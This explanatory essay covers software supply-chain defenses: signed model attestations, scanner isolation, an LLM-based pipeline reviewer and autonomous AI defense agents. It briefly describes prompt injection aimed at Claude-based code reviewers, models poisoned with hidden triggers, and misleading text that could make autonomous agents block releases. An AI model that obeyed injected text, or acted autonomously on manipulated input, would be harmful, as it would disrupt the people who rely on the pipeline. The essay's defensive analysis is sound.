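On Tuesday night, the training job trains a new adapter for an approved base model on recent tickets. In the job's test, the new model sends 94% of 2,000 labelled tickets to the right department, above the team's minimum of 92%. The job packages the model, stores it in the company's registry and signs an attestation that contains the test result and the hashes of the inputs. An automated commit then puts the model's new digest in the deployment file. When the request reaches Kubernetes, the checker finds valid attestations for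 both the image and the model, so the new version starts.

An engineer finds a better base model on Hugging Face and edits the deployment file to fetch it by name. Kubernetes rejects the request because the reference has no digest. The engineer copies the model to the company's registry and adds the digest, but Kubernetes rejects it again because the training workflow never signed the model. The existing version keeps running, so customers notice nothing. The engineer now has to ask the model's owner to approve the new base and then run the training job, as the team intended.

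The same rule would admit a program that contains the approved model but downloads a different one after it starts. To prevent this, the team also has to block the running container from reaching Hugging Face. A model trained on poisoned tickets would pass too, if the test tickets don't contain the attacker's trigger.

A rule that trusts another company's signature can also admit malicious code. In October, LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious release, so a cluster that checked only for that signature would probably have accepted it. Requiring every image to spend three days in the deploying company's registry before deployment would have kept it out. LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on October 23, and companies whose rules named the old key would have had to update them before accepting new releases.

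The last sentence of the team's rule involves a trade-off. If the checker breaks down, refusing everything also blocks urgent fixes, but letting everything through gives an attacker a reason to break the checker. Refusing is the safer choice for a ticket classifier, because the old version can keep working for a few hours. The team would still need an emergency override, preferably one that records who used it and expires the same day.

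### When the security tool is the way in

LiteLLM would have been safer in March if it had not run a security scanner. Every automated check adds software to the pipeline. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, warns in *Proactive Defense* (2026) that attackers target security scanners and AI developer tools because these tools have elevated privileges in build pipelines.

In response, Dholakia and Jaff planned to divide LiteLLM's pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in its own environment, so that a compromised scanner would have no access to publishing credentials. They also planned to pin the pipeline's tools and wait before upgrading them.

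Jobs that run in separate environments can still compromise each other through shared files. The build cache linked a low-privilege job to a high-privilege one at both Cline and TanStack, so a scanner should not be able to write to any cache that the release job reads. The release job should also publish the file that the build produced, never a copy that the scanner returns. A compromised scanner could still report that a dangerous file is clean, but the team would be about as exposed as it would be without a scanner, provided that nobody has dropped another check because the scanner seemed to cover it.

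LiteLLM says it published its first release from the new pipeline on March 30. The October attack did not come through a scanner, so it shows that other routes were still open, not that isolation failed.

This objection applies more to scanners than to hash checks or waiting periods. Comparing a hash takes a few lines of code and needs no secrets, and a waiting period is a single setting. A scanner is a large program that needs frequent updates and reads files that may come from attackers. A team with limited time should therefore start with pinning and waiting periods, then add scanners once it has a safe place to run them.

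### AI as a reviewer of pipeline changes

Elastic has released an open-source tool that uses a language model to look for malicious changes to pipelines. It runs when someone opens a pull request or pushes to a protected branch, and it checks changes to workflow files, build files and certain developer settings. The tool first searches these changes with more than 50 text patterns for warning signs, such as the new use of a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets. It then sends Claude the changes, the pattern matches and information about the author, including the age of the account. Claude returns a verdict with a severity rating, and teams can block changes above a certain rating.

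Elastic's tool examines at most 10,000 characters of changes per file to defend against padding. With a single limit for the whole pull request, an attacker could add a long harmless file to push the malicious one out of view. A long change to a single file could presumably still hide malicious code past the limit, so a sensible team would have a person review any change that exceeds it.

The tool comes with 19 malicious examples modeled on real incidents, four benign ones, and automated tests of the patterns. These can show that the patterns match the techniques they were written to match, and that a later edit hasn't broken them. They provide little evidence that the patterns would detect new attacks, since the same incidents shaped both the patterns and the examples.

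Four benign examples are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. A reviewer that wrongly flagged half of all harmless changes would get all four right about one time in 16. Real pipelines have many harmless changes for each malicious one, so that rate will largely determine whether developers keep reading the warnings.

The tool would have had little to examine in some of the 2026 attacks. TanStack's attackers did not modify the release workflow, according to *CVE-2026-45321* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database's entry on the attack. LiteLLM's October attacker built the release in a different repository, where the tool would not have run if it was installed in the official one. The tool is better suited to campaigns that add malicious workflow files, but if the attacker pushes straight to the main branch, the malicious workflow may start at the same time as the review.

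The reviewer also reads text that an attacker wrote. Elastic notes that the hackerbot-claw campaign, which led to the theft from Trivy, tried prompt injection against code reviewers based on Claude. In Elastic's design, pattern matches are only advisory input to the model and can't block a change. A team could instead let the clearest warning signs block a change until a person reviews it, regardless of the model's verdict.

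### AI agents that act on their own

Syed, Belgaum and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI for Autonomous Defense in Software Supply Chain Security*, go further by letting AI agents respond to problems without waiting for a person. Five specialized agents watch code, dependencies, pipeline logs, access permissions and configuration. A language model interprets what they find, and a second component chooses a response, such as blocking a build, quarantining a dependency or asking for a review. The researchers trained this second component by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for stopping attacks and penalizing it for false alarms and for slowing the build.

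The researchers trained the system on 50,000 simulated pipeline runs, then tuned it further on real pipelines. They tested it in simulation and on the pipeline services GitHub Actions and Jenkins, using open-source projects with known flaws. Builds took less than 6% longer on average, and the system carried out more than 90% of its responses without human help. Without the language model, it missed noticeably more of the flaws that depend on what the code means.

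These results support the claim that such a system can connect to real pipelines without slowing them much, but they give much weaker support for the claim that it protects them. The paper presents its detection scores only as charts and doesn't give the number of projects, runs or attacks behind them. The 90% figure measures how often the system acted alone, not how often it was right, so a system that confidently blocked harmless builds would score just as well.

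The tests also focused on ordinary software flaws and configuration errors. The researchers say the system caught malicious dependency updates in real pipelines, but they do not say how many it missed. They did not test it against text written to mislead its agents, which is the most important attack on this kind of defense.

Such an attack could do more damage here than against Elastic's reviewer, because Syed and colleagues' agents can pause builds and revoke credentials. An outsider who learned to trigger those responses could block a company's software releases without stealing anything. The ticket team could reasonably try the system in a mode where it only makes recommendations, and compare them with its engineers' decisions. Without a few months of such comparisons, the team has little basis for letting the agents act alone.
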